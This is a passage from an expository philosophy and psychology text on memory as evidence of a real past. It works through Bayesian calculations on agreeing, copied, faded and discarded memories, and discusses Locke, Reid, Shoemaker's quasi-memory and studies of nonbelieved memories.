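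Conway later described two demands on this system, correspondence and coherence. Correspondence means that memories should match what happened. Without it, she could not rely on remembering that she had already locked the shop. Coherence means that memories should fit her goals, her beliefs about herself and the rest of her life story. When the two demands conflict, she may distort a memory that doesn't fit, or find it hard to recall.

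Suppose she thinks of herself as someone who has always worked hard. On Conway's account, she will recall the early buses more easily than the mornings when she overslept. Her memories of that summer will consistently show her as hard-working, but partly because her idea of herself helped select them. Their consistency is better evidence of how she sees herself now than of how she behaved at the bakery.

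Wardell and colleagues found that students whose memories had changed more in how far they saw themselves from the outside, as an observer would, were less consistent about what they had thought and felt. This correlation fits this account, but it does not show that the students' ideas of themselves caused the changes.

If Conway is right, a person's memories are more like witnesses who met beforehand to make their stories match than like Lewis's independent witnesses.

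### What copying does to the value of agreement

We can adapt the witness formula to measure how much this dependence weakens the evidence from agreement. As with the number plate, suppose there are ten possible answers and each memory is right with probability 0.3 if it arises independently. Each then gives a particular wrong name with probability 0.7/9, or about 0.078. Suppose also that both memories give "Colin", but the memory of the badge copies the memory of the introduction half the time.

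If Colin is right, the first memory gives his name with probability 0.3. The second then gives it either by copying, which has probability 0.5, or by arising independently and being right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.3. The probability that both give "Colin" is therefore

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195

If Colin is wrong, the same steps give

0.078 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.078) = 0.078 × 0.539 ≈ 0.042

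"Colin" had a probability of 0.1 to begin with, and the other names together had 0.9. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that Colin is right is now

(0.1 × 0.195) / (0.1 × 0.195 + 0.9 × 0.042) ≈ 0.34

Without copying, the probability would have been 0.62. If the second memory always copies the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.30, as it was with the first memory alone. The next table extends the calculation to ten memories, where each one after the first either copies the first or arises independently.

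| How often later memories copy the first | Two agree | Ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.62 | over 0.999 |
| One time in ten | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Half the time | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Always | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even a little copying takes away much of what a second memory adds. Having many memories can make up for occasional copying, but not for constant copying. The woman would also struggle to tell which row applies to her, because a copied detail may seem as much like a memory as any other detail.

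Studies of repeated interviews suggest that agreement between two tellings by the same person is some evidence of accuracy, but weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Someone who misremembers a detail in the first interview may well repeat the mistake in the second. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, details that eyewitnesses gave in both interviews were 88 per cent accurate, while details that appeared only in the second were 71 per cent accurate. If two independent witnesses were each right 71 per cent of the time, and a question had ten possible answers, they would be right 98 per cent of the time when they agreed. The comparison is rough, since interview details don't come with ten possible answers.

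Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, also found that people were more accurate about details they reported consistently. In their study, people whose recall was more inconsistent were less accurate overall, whereas the interview study found only a weak relationship between overall consistency and accuracy (a correlation of 0.16, which could have been due to chance). It therefore seems safer to use consistency to judge a particular detail than a person's whole memory.

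Schemas also weaken agreement as evidence, because they can make two memories agree even if neither copies the other. Suppose that half the time a memory gives whatever usually happens, and otherwise it works as before. For simplicity, suppose too that the usual answer starts out no more probable than the other nine. Two memories that agree on the usual answer then raise its probability only from 0.10 to 0.14, while two that agree on a particular unusual answer still raise that answer's probability to 0.62. The schema halves the chance that a memory gives the unusual answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

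So if the woman has two memories of hot ovens, their agreement is weak evidence, since anyone would expect a bakery to have hot ovens. Two memories of a parrot in the manager's office would be much stronger evidence, provided that she did not build one from the other or get both from a story her brother tells.

This dependence does not make an individual memory less credible. If a memory is 94 per cent likely to be right, as the details in Diamond, Armson and Levine's study were, it remains so when a second memory merely copies it. Dependence does the most harm among memories that are too weak to be convincing on their own, which is where Lewis most needed agreement.

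### Does remembering need a trace of the event?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who reconstructs an event in this way is remembering it. Martin and Deutscher (1966) defended a causal theory, on which a person remembers an event only if they experienced it and now represent it because of that experience. The experience must also have left a trace, an inner state that preserves some of the experience's content and helps produce the later representation.

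One of their examples shows why they thought accuracy was not enough. A man called Kent has a car accident and later loses all memory of it through a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist who knows nothing about Kent then makes a group of people, including Kent, believe that they were in an accident, and by coincidence the details match Kent's. Kent's belief is accurate, but he does not remember the accident, because his experience of it played no part in producing the belief.

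Martin and Deutscher's better-known example is a painter who thinks he has imagined a farmyard scene that he saw as a child. They say that he is remembering it, although he doesn't believe he is. In source-monitoring terms, he has mistaken a memory for imagination, while the people in the shopping-mall experiments made the opposite mistake.

Russell doubted that philosophers should assume there are traces. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he suggested that a past experience might cause a present memory directly, with nothing in between to carry its influence. Writing in 2001, Bernecker accepted that the physiological evidence for traces was inconclusive, but he argued that we cannot make sense of some features of memory without them.

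Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defends a rival view, the simulation theory. He thinks remembering always involves some "making things up" and does not require a trace of the event. It does require a reliable system, one that tends to produce mostly accurate representations, at least under normal conditions. If the system is unreliable, the person is confabulating.

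Suppose that the woman has no memory trace of her sixth birthday party, but she knows the house, has seen the photographs and has heard her parents' stories. She uses these to picture the party accurately. She does not remember it according to the causal theory, but she may according to the simulation theory. Either way, the scene she pictures contains only information from these sources. If she checks it against the photographs and they match, she learns nothing new about the party, because she used the photographs to construct the scene.

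The causal theory makes a genuine memory excellent evidence, since nobody can remember an event in Martin and Deutscher's sense unless it happened. But Kent cannot tell by introspection that he lacks a trace, and anyone else who wonders whether an apparent memory is genuine has the same problem. The theory is more useful for deciding how strongly agreement between memories supports them. The woman's memories of the introduction and the badge can count as nearly independent if the two experiences left separate traces and each memory draws mainly on its own, but they count as little more than one memory if both draw on the same trace.

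The simulation theory bases the value of a memory on how reliable the system that produced it is. Someone who knew that her memory system was right nine times out of ten would have good reason to trust any one memory, but she could not work out from that figure how much to trust several memories that agree. A system that always filled in the usual course of events might be right most of the time, and the memories it produced would agree even when they were wrong.

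The theories also differ about a woman whom a designer made five minutes ago with a complete set of invented memories. On the causal theory, she remembers nothing about her supposed childhood, because she had no experiences that could have left traces. The simulation theory is less clear about her. Michaelian allows that a reliable system can by chance produce many inaccurate representations, so her memory system might count as reliable if it would work well once she had real experiences to draw on, even though nearly everything she now seems to remember is false.

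## Forgetting, gaps and the continuity of one life

Recall in *The Truth Is Out There* was accurate but sparse, which suggests that people forget far more of their past than they invent. The woman who worked at the bakery for a summer may now have a dozen memories of it. She remembers nothing of most days of her life, yet she believes she lived through all of them.

### How fast memories fade

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first rigorous measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and timed how long he took to relearn them. His measure, savings, is the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. If a list takes 25 minutes to learn and 20 minutes to relearn the next day, the savings are 20 per cent.

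Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment. Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of 104 syllables. The table compares his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
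| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. Ebbinghaus lost about two-thirds of his savings in the first day, but only another 13 percentage points in the next thirty. Dros's last figure is unusually low, perhaps partly because he learned all the lists for that interval early in the experiment, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises it to 14 per cent, still well below the others.

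Stories are closer to real life than syllables. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, played people two short stories, one of them about a father and son who crash a bicycle. They gave a point for each of 12 main events, such as hitting a tree, and for each of 12 details, such as the boy sitting on the handlebars. In their third experiment, people scored 9.9 for main events straight afterwards and 5.6 a month later, keeping 57 per cent of their score. Their score for details fell from 7.0 to 1.6, so they kept only 23 per cent of it.

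Not every study finds this difference. *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting* reports that gist and details sometimes fade at similar rates, especially when people remember pictures of objects.

Recalling an event also slows forgetting. Sacripante and colleagues tested another group after three days and again after a month, when it scored 8.1 for main events and 3.1 for details. So an event that a family often talks about may be remembered in much more detail than its age would suggest.

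### Early childhood and youth

People forget some periods of their lives more than others. Adults remember little or nothing from their first three or four years, a gap psychologists call childhood amnesia. *Manipulating the reported age in earliest memories in a Dutch community sample* gives the average age at the earliest memory in Western studies as three and a half.

That average may be too high because people misdate their earliest memories. Wang and Peterson (2016), in *The Fate of Childhood Memories*, followed 37 children for eight years, starting when they were between four and nine. At first the children dated their earliest memories to just under three years old on average. Eight years later they dated the same events to nearly four and a half. When the researchers read them summaries of other children's memories, the children always said those events had not happened to them.

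Carole Peterson now thinks the true average age of people's earliest memory is about two and a half, according to Memorial University's *Psychology researcher finds memories can start from age two-and-a-half*. She adds that people often come up with earlier memories when asked for a few more. But pressing people can also produce memories that are too early to be credible. In one experiment described in the Dutch study, suggestion and visualisation lowered the average from 3.7 years to 1.6.

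Older adults also remember more from their youth than a simple forgetting curve would predict. *Understanding the reminiscence bump* (Munawar, Kuhn and Haque, 2018) reviews 68 studies of this effect. The extra memories came from the ages of about 10 to 30 when researchers asked for important events, and from about 5 to 30 when they asked what a word brought to mind. *Retrospective Life History Survey Revealed Autobiographical Memory Bump* (Larkina, Meister and Smith, 2019) surveyed 3,088 older Americans. Eighty per cent reported events from their twenties, compared with 47 to 66 per cent for other decades.

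The reminiscence bump also appears when people have plenty of time to think. Benz, Pierce and Flood (2020), in *The Reminiscence Bump Effect in Autobiographies*, counted 1,911 events in 16 published autobiographies and found that 46 per cent came from the ages of 18 to 32. The autobiographers were 66 on average at publication, so those fifteen years made up less than a quarter of their lives.

### Why vague memories prove less by agreeing

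When memories lose detail, their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the woman has two independent memories of the bakery door's colour, which could be any of ten, and each memory is right 60 per cent of the time. If she remembers navy blue both times, the probability that the door was navy blue rises from 0.10 to 0.95, according to the witness formula.

Now suppose the memories fade until she can tell only whether the door was dark or light, and that five of the ten colours are dark. Each memory is now right 78 per cent of the time, because confusing navy blue with brown no longer counts as a mistake. If both memories are of a dark door, the probability that the door was dark rises from 0.50 to 0.92. That is still high, but the claim is much less specific than one that names the colour.

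The loss matters more when she asks whether her memories have anything to do with a real past. Two memories with randomly chosen colours would agree 10 per cent of the time, while two real memories of the kind described would agree 38 per cent of the time, so agreement favours real memories by a factor of 3.8. If she remembered only "dark" or "light", random memories would agree 50 per cent of the time and real ones 65 per cent, and the factor would fall to 1.3. Ten such agreements about separate matters would favour real memories by about 590,000 to 1 if she still remembered the colours, but by only about 15 to 1 if she remembered just "dark" or "light".

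### The pattern of loss as evidence

Forgetting removes evidence of a real past, but the pattern it leaves may provide some. *Older adults report moderately more detailed autobiographical memories* describes how people recall many recent events, with the number falling steeply as events get older. The psychologists who study this pattern do not use it to argue for a real past, so the argument that follows is an inference from their findings.

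If chance had formed all the woman's memories this morning, those that seem recent would be no more likely to be detailed than those that seem old. Suppose she compares eight everyday memories, from yesterday's lunch back to a day at primary school, and finds that the older the memory, the vaguer it is. Random memories would show this exact order once in 40,320 (8!) cases. Real memories often break the pattern, since a car crash can stay vivid for decades. But even if someone with a real past would show the perfect order only one time in twenty, finding it would favour a real past over chance by about 2,000 to 1.

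This assumes that she did not use the vagueness of the memories to date them. If she assumes a memory is old because it is faint, she will find the same pattern in any set of memories, including random ones. She would do better to choose memories that she can date another way, such as by the house she was living in.

The reminiscence bump is weaker evidence than the fading, because a bump can also appear in accounts of lives that nobody has lived. One explanation that Munawar and colleagues found well supported is that every culture has a life script, a shared idea of which important events happen in a life and when, which places most of them in early adulthood. In a Danish study they reviewed, the events schoolchildren described in their own future lives clustered in young adulthood. In an American study, students who had read a novel showed a bump for events from around the age of 20.

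A bump that matches public history is more convincing. Another study in the review found that older people in Bangladesh had a second bump from ages 35 to 55, which corresponded to the years of conflict that led to the country's independence. The script for an ordinary life would not explain the extra memories from those years.

A designer could easily copy all of this. Anyone can look up a forgetting curve, and copying a real person's memories would reproduce both the fading and the bump. The pattern is therefore evidence only against a designer who neglected to make older memories fainter.

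### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People often forget how they learned something but go on believing it. The woman believes she had measles when she was three. She doesn't remember being ill, and she no longer knows whether her mother told her or she read it in her medical records. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of forgotten evidence and says that philosophers usually credit Gilbert Harman (1986) with developing it. If a belief is justified only when it fits the evidence a person has, hers seems unjustified, yet it would be strange to tell her to give it up.

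Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply that she still has evidence, though not her original evidence. She has reason to think that she usually forms beliefs for good reasons and that her memory is fairly accurate. That evidence makes her belief reasonable, but it equally supports everything else she believes without knowing why, so it cannot help her decide whether the measles is more doubtful than the chickenpox.

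Most philosophers who discuss the problem prefer preservationism, the view that a belief justified when someone formed it stays justified as long as memory keeps it, unless there is a reason for doubt. On this view, it doesn't matter that the woman has forgotten the medical records. A copy of her made five minutes ago would have the same belief about measles, but no earlier justification for memory to preserve.

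The two main objections come from process reliabilism and the psychology of reconstruction. Process reliabilists think that memory can preserve justification only if it is reliable, so they would first have to show that it is. The second objection is that if memory usually changes what it stores, the belief she has now may not be the one she formed, and then there is nothing to preserve. This is more serious for a remembered scene than for a short fact like having had measles, which is either remembered or forgotten.

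Forgetting can also remove reasons for doubt. Suppose the woman's brother once showed her a letter proving that he was the one who had measles, and she has forgotten it. Feldman and Matthew McGrath hold that the letter no longer counts against her belief, because none of her present evidence supports giving it up. Many others reject the idea that she could become justified merely by forgetting, because they think memory can preserve a justification but cannot create one.

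Both sides are discussing whether she is reasonable. Forgetting the source creates a different problem for estimating the probability that her past is real, because she can no longer tell which of her beliefs are independent. She may also believe that she missed a cousin's wedding when she was three, which fits with her having had measles, but she has forgotten whether both beliefs came from one story her mother told.

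### From remembered events to one person

Even if the events the woman remembers did happen, it does not follow that they all happened to her. Locke used memory to make that connection. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, Locke is usually read as saying that being the same person consists in having the same memories.

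Thomas Reid's best-known objection, from 1785, concerns a brave officer. As a schoolboy, he was beaten for robbing an orchard. As a young soldier, he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the beating. Late in life he became a general, who remembered capturing the flag but had completely forgotten the beating. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the soldier, and the soldier is the same person as the boy, so the general is the boy. But Reid pointed out that Locke's view also implies that the general is not the boy, because he has no memory of the beating.

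Later followers of Locke avoid the contradiction by allowing memories to form a chain. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* explains that a later person can be the same as an earlier one without remembering the earlier one's experiences, if the later person remembers the experiences of someone in between who did remember them. The general is then the same person as the boy, because he remembers the soldier's experiences and the soldier remembered the boy's. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modern version of Reid's text, thinks Locke may have taken this for granted.

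Chains of memories can reach further back than anyone's present memories. The children whom Wang and Peterson interviewed at four or five could describe events from before they were three, and an adult who has lost those memories may still remember being five. But no chain is likely to reach back to birth. Hershenov (2007), in *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation*, notes that Locke's view therefore seems to imply that none of us was ever an infant. He argues that the view also requires backward causation, and that chains don't remove that problem.

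The repair also works better as a definition than as evidence. It relies on the soldier's memory of the beating, and the general has no way of knowing that this memory existed unless he remembers having once remembered the beating or finds an old letter in which he mentioned it.

Reid thought Locke had confused identity with the evidence for it. Remembering that he did something convinced Reid that he had done it, but the memory did not make it true. He could also have done it and forgotten. Reid's view seems better for judging what memories show, since people normally take themselves to have lived through far more than they remember.

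### Memories that might be someone else's

Bishop Butler, another eighteenth-century critic of Locke, objected that memory presupposes identity and so cannot explain it. George IV seemed to remember fighting at Waterloo, but this does not make him one of the soldiers there. To exclude him, a follower of Locke must count only genuine memories. But a memory of an experience is genuine only if the experience was one's own, so defining identity by genuine memory already assumes identity.

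In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) introduced quasi-memory to answer the objection that defining personal identity through memory is circular. A quasi-memory is like a memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. On the version that most later philosophers use, the experience must also have caused the quasi-memory in the right way. If a surgeon could copy a baker's memory of burning her hand into another woman's brain, that woman would quasi-remember the burn as if it had happened to her. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences, so a philosopher can define identity through quasi-memory without presupposing identity.

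Philosophers still dispute whether this works. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends the approach against John McDowell, who argued that Butler's objection applies to it too. Marya Schechtman objected that a memory would lose some of its content in another person's mind, because that content depends partly on the rest of the rememberer's psychology. In *Further thoughts on memory*, Bernecker replies that a memory's content depends instead on the rememberer's relation to their physical and social surroundings.

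Quasi-memory also helps test what apparent memories show by themselves. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, points out that someone who quasi-remembers doing something can infer only that somebody did it. Shoemaker argued that if quasi-memories only had to match somebody's past experience, with no causal link to it, even a remembered sequence could mislead. Suppose Ann boils a kettle. Beth then makes tea while quasi-remembering the boiling as if she had done it. Later, Carol has a quasi-memory that matches Beth's whole state of mind. Carol seems to remember boiling the kettle and then making the tea, but Ann did the first and Beth the second.

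The same goes for objects. Carol might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom, when in fact one person saw a stone roll down the upper half of one hill and someone else saw a different stone roll down the lower half of a different hill. Shoemaker concluded that nobody could reconstruct any part of the world's history from quasi-memories of this kind, however many there were. They would show only that events of certain types had happened at some time to things of certain types.

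A causal link makes quasi-memories more informative. If causes act through an unbroken path in space and time, as people usually suppose, the original event must lie on a path to the person who now quasi-remembers it. That path could still start with somebody else. In ordinary life the woman can ignore this possibility, because she knows of no surgeon who can move memories between people. But her knowledge of surgeons comes from the world she remembers, so it doesn't help if a designer made her from other people's memories.

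### The years between memories

Reid thought that one genuine memory was enough to prove a continuous life. He remembered a conversation with a Dr Stewart twenty years earlier, so he must have existed then. He also held that nothing can stop existing and later exist again, so he must have existed at every moment since. If he was right, the woman's memory of the bakery shows that she has existed every day since then, including the days she has forgotten. His principle can be disputed, because a watch seems to be the same watch after a repairer takes it apart and reassembles it, though it is doubtful whether there was a watch in between.

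The causal theory of memory offers another route that doesn't depend on Reid's principle. If the woman remembers the bakery because her summer there left a trace, something, normally her brain, must have carried that trace through the years since. However, a designer could have kept the trace in a recording and put it into a new brain this morning, so the argument shows that something lasted through those years, but not that she did.

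Forgotten periods are seldom much evidence against a continuous life. Suppose someone remembers one ordinary day in a hundred. If she lived through a particular Tuesday, she had a 99 per cent chance of forgetting it, so having no memory of it is hardly evidence that she didn't live through it. But if she remembers or forgets each day independently, she would forget all 365 days of a year only about 2.6 per cent of the time. A missing year would therefore favour some special explanation, such as a serious illness or a year she never lived through, by up to 39 to 1. A blank before the age of three needs no special explanation, because nearly everyone has one.

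Even if a person existed throughout a period she has forgotten, her memories from before and after it don't establish most of what she did during it. They may establish where she was living and whom she knew, since these usually change slowly, but she needs other people or records to learn the rest. Reid relied on such evidence for his own infancy. He wrote that he knew who had given birth to him and nursed him, though he remembered neither event.

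## What discarding conflicting memories does to the evidence

People dismiss some of their apparent memories as dreams or mistakes and forget others. If they mostly lose the ones that conflict with the rest, the remaining memories will agree with each other, whatever their source. This selection can make a person's memories more coherent without making them better evidence of a real past.

### Choosing between memories that conflict

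Suppose the woman from the bakery has four apparent memories:

1. Colin managed the shop for the whole of her summer there.
2. Colin first came to the shop after it got new ovens.
3. The new ovens arrived the winter after she left.
4. She caught the first bus to work.

Memories 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule for such cases that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1973. Under this rule, she should first find the maximal consistent subsets of her memories, which are the consistent sets that would become contradictory if she added any of her other memories. There are three, each made up of memory 4 and two of the others. She should then accept the most plausible set. If she got memory 2 from another assistant's gossip and is surer of the rest, she will drop memory 2.

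She can accept the memory of the bus without settling the question about Colin. *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises* (1970) separates conclusions that follow from every maximal consistent subset from those that follow from at least one, and the bus is in all three subsets. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) generalises Rescher's approach by ranking assumptions by reliability and using the ranking only when a contradiction appears. Most people probably treat their memories in much the same way, but this means they never examine a memory that isn't involved in a contradiction.

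Thagard's method, which Poston used in the form of ECHO, accepts or rejects items according to how well they fit together. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) treat each link between two items as a weighted constraint. You satisfy the constraint by accepting both or rejecting both if they fit together, and by accepting only one if they conflict. The best division into accepted and rejected items is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. There are too many possible divisions to check them all, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for just 100 items, but approximate methods work well.

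The man with memories of both Lima and Leeds cannot use these constraints to work out where he grew up. He satisfies them all whether he accepts the Lima memories and rejects the Leeds ones or does the reverse. Swapping the accepted and rejected items never changes the total weight of the satisfied constraints. Thagard avoids this problem by giving statements that describe observations some acceptability of their own. If the man is holding a school photograph taken in Leeds, that could decide the matter. His memories alone could not, because he can observe only that he seems to remember living in each city, not that he actually lived there.

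Susan Haack's crossword analogy also allows for discarding, since, as van Cleve notes, a solver sometimes gives up an answer because it does not fit the others. But Haack adds that a belief's justification depends partly on how much of the relevant evidence the person has considered, just as a solver should be more confident when more of the puzzle is complete. If solvers could delete any clue whose answer didn't fit, they could complete every puzzle, so completion alone would not justify more confidence in their answers.

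BonJour asked how coherence could ever justify rejecting a belief that had some credibility to begin with. The witness formula shows how. Suppose the woman has three independent memories of the manager's name, each right with probability 0.3, and there are ten possible names. Two of the memories are of "Colin" and the third is of "Kevin". By itself, the third memory would give Kevin a probability of 0.30, but the other two reduce this to 0.14, so she has good reason to reject the name. She should still count the third memory as evidence, because it lowers the probability of Colin from 0.62 to 0.56.

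### Ten memories, three of which conflict

Ignoring conflicting memories can do much more damage when the question is whether she has a real past at all. Suppose she has a main story of her life and ten other memories, each of which either fits the story or conflicts with it. Each memory independently fits with probability 0.9 if her past is real, and with probability 0.5 if her memories are noise, with no link to anything that happened. Seven fit and three conflict.

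Each fitting memory multiplies the odds of a real past by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each conflicting memory multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The likelihood ratio for all ten is therefore

1.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.49

The memories favour noise by about two to one, so if she began with even odds, the probability that her past is real is now about 33 per cent.

If she drops the three conflicting memories and counts the other seven as if she had never had the others, the ratio is 1.8⁷, or about 61. The probability of a real past rises to 98 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about her past.

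If she always removes memories that conflict, the remaining memories are certain to agree, whether her past is real or her memories are noise. Their agreement alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. She can still recover the correct figure of 0.49 if she knows that she began with ten memories and removed three.

She must also have chosen the main story before looking at the ten memories. Suppose instead that she adopts whichever of two opposite stories most of the memories support, where any memory that conflicts with one story fits the other. Noise can now produce a seven-to-three split in favour of either story, so such a split is twice as likely to arise from noise, and the ratio falls to about 0.24. Anyone who uses Rescher's or Thagard's method chooses a story and rejects the conflicting memories in a single step, so they must allow for this as well.

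### Good reasons for leaving a memory out

She can safely leave out a memory if her reason has nothing to do with whether it fits. Suppose she goes through all ten memories looking for signs that they came from dreams, such as remembering that she woke up immediately afterwards. She finds signs of this kind in two of the conflicting memories and one of the fitting ones. That leaves six that fit and one that conflicts:

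1.8⁶ × 0.2 ≈ 6.8

The evidence now favours a real past. Leaving out her dreams is legitimate if each dream is just as likely to fit her story when the story is true as when her memories are noise. Each dream then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so leaving it out does not change the balance of evidence.

But she has to check all ten memories. If she had looked for signs of dreaming only in the three that conflict, she would have removed two of them and kept all seven that fit. The ratio would have been about 12, nearly twice the correct figure, even though she would have had a good reason for each removal.

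Philosophers distinguish two ways in which new evidence can weaken old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who tells you that his name is Fritz. If you learn that he is a pathological liar, this undercuts his statement, because it breaks the connection between what he says and the truth. If someone else credibly tells you that his name is Leopold, this rebuts the statement by supporting a different answer. A sign of dreaming undercuts a memory, while a conflicting memory rebuts it. Rebuttal works in both directions. If a memory of spending August in Wales counts against having spent it at the bakery, the bakery memories count equally against Wales, so both have to stay in the calculation.

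Olsson recounts a detective story by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield that shows how to resolve a conflict properly. Several credible witnesses saw Mr Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him, and so can set the alibi aside. If the detective had merely assumed there was a twin because the witnesses would otherwise disagree, the alibi would still count in Dunnit's favour.

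### Can knowledge entitle you to ignore evidence?

These calculations follow the requirement of total evidence, the general rule that people should base their degrees of belief on all the evidence they have. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz states this rule and defends it with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that gathering evidence maximises expected value if the cost is negligible. Someone who looks at such evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it. They will change their plans only if the evidence makes another choice look better, so they cannot expect to lose by looking.

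In a 1972 lecture, Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls the dogmatism paradox. Suppose the woman knows that she spent August at the bakery. Any evidence that she was elsewhere is then misleading, because it counts against something true. It seems people should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. She can therefore disregard her apparent memory of Wales, and by the same reasoning she can disregard photographs of herself there and anything her brother tells her about the trip.

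Most philosophers accept Gilbert Harman's reply that new evidence can change what a person knows. Once the woman recalls Wales, she may no longer know that she was at the bakery, and if so, she no longer knows that the memory of Wales is misleading.

Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could get round this by avoiding the evidence. While she still knows about the bakery, the woman could decide never to open the photograph album. Bob Beddor argued in 2019 that such a plan is irrational. Good's proof shows that avoiding free evidence is irrational, and Beddor adds that it is irrational to intend to do something you can foresee will be irrational.

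Harman's reply also does not cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. If you know a coin is fair and it lands heads several times in a row, you may still know it is fair, but it would be dogmatic to give the run no weight. This case matters most for memory, because conflicts tend to turn up one at a time. Suppose the odds of a real past are 10,000 to 1, and each conflicting memory multiplies them by 0.2. After one conflict they are still 2,000 to 1, and the woman can reasonably remain confident. After five they are only 3.2 to 1. If she dismissed each conflict as misleading and then ignored it, she would still believe the odds were 10,000 to 1.

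### The case for pruning

Every kind of inquiry discards some data. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the electron's charge using tiny charged droplets, they set aside some drops because their values were too far from the plausible range. Gerald Holton read the notebooks in 1978 and was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had left out. Rachel Fraser considers discarding data in this way viciously circular, since Millikan used his idea of the right answer to select the evidence for it.

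The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a defence of discarding some of the data, which compares the data to a jigsaw puzzle mixed with pieces from another puzzle. Once you have made a complete picture from some of the pieces, you can put the others away. *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence* adds that many working statistical procedures leave out some of the evidence because using it all would be too unwieldy. *Resolving contradictions* (1994) argues that when a body of information is inconsistent, we can usually assume that most of it is still true, and it would be a great loss to let a small contradiction destroy it. In standard logic, even a small contradiction would make all of the information useless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

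One conflicting memory can cancel almost all the evidence from a good record if you assume that good records contain almost no mistakes. Suppose that with a real past, each memory would fit the main story with probability 0.999 instead of 0.9. Nine fitting memories then favour a real past by about 507 to 1, but adding one conflicting memory reduces the ratio to 1.01 to 1. The problem comes from assuming that only one real memory in a thousand goes wrong, so the woman doesn't need to discard the conflicting memory to solve it. With the earlier figure of 0.9, nine fitting memories and one conflicting memory favour a real past by about 40 to 1.

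The jigsaw works instead because pieces from the wrong puzzle hardly ever fit. Suppose the woman's story is so detailed that a memory made of noise would fit it only one time in a hundred. Counting all ten memories, seven that fit and three that conflict would then favour a real past by about 49 billion to 1. In that case she can set the conflicting memories aside without much risk, but she gains nothing by leaving them out of the count. When noise fits the story more easily, as in the original example, the conflicting memories decide the result. Discarding them is therefore a reasonable way to decide what to believe about particular events, provided that she still counts them when she asks how far to trust her memory as a whole.

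### Memories that people stop believing

People can often count the memories they have discarded, because a memory may remain vivid after they stop believing it. The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when he was a small child. As *Unringing the bell* recounts, he learned as an adult that the nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack. Her admission undercut the memory by explaining where it came from, so he had a good reason to set it aside.

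In 2010 Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey published the first empirical study of such cases, *Nonbelieved Memories*. About 20 per cent of their initial sample reported at least one nonbelieved memory. They had most of the qualities of believed memories, including the sense of reliving the event, but people rated them as less connected to other events they remembered. This could mean that people stop believing memories that don't fit, or that they stop making connections to a memory once they disbelieve it.

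In *Reasons for Withdrawing Belief in Vivid Autobiographical Memories*, Scoboria, Boucher and Mazzoni asked 374 students why they had stopped believing a memory. Many gave more than one reason, and the researchers judged which was the main one.

| Reason | Mentioned by | Main reason for |
|---|---|---|
| What other people said or could not confirm | 53% | 42% |
| The event was implausible | 35% | 20% |
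| It came from a dream, imagination or some other source | 29% | 9% |
| General beliefs about memory | 18% | 6% |
| Something odd about the memory itself | 16% | 7% |
| It did not suit their view of themselves or someone else | 12% | 6% |
| Photographs, documents or other outside evidence | 11% | 7% |
| They did not want to remember it | 4% | 1% |

Some reasons for rejecting a memory don't depend on whether it fits the person's other memories. For example, a student who remembers a deep cut but has no scar has outside evidence against the memory. But a student who rejects a memory because "I would never have done that" is discarding it for not fitting, and the memories that remain will suit the student's self-image whether or not that image is accurate. Implausibility is also a kind of poor fit, though it can be a good reason to doubt a memory, such as one of meeting Santa Claus.

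The dream explanations are less reassuring than they seem. Nearly a third of the students mentioned a dream or some other source, but this was seldom their main reason for giving up the memory. Scoboria and colleagues suggest that people may adopt such an explanation only after something else has made them doubt the memory, perhaps to justify giving it up. If so, they are like the woman who looked for signs of dreaming only in the memories that conflicted.

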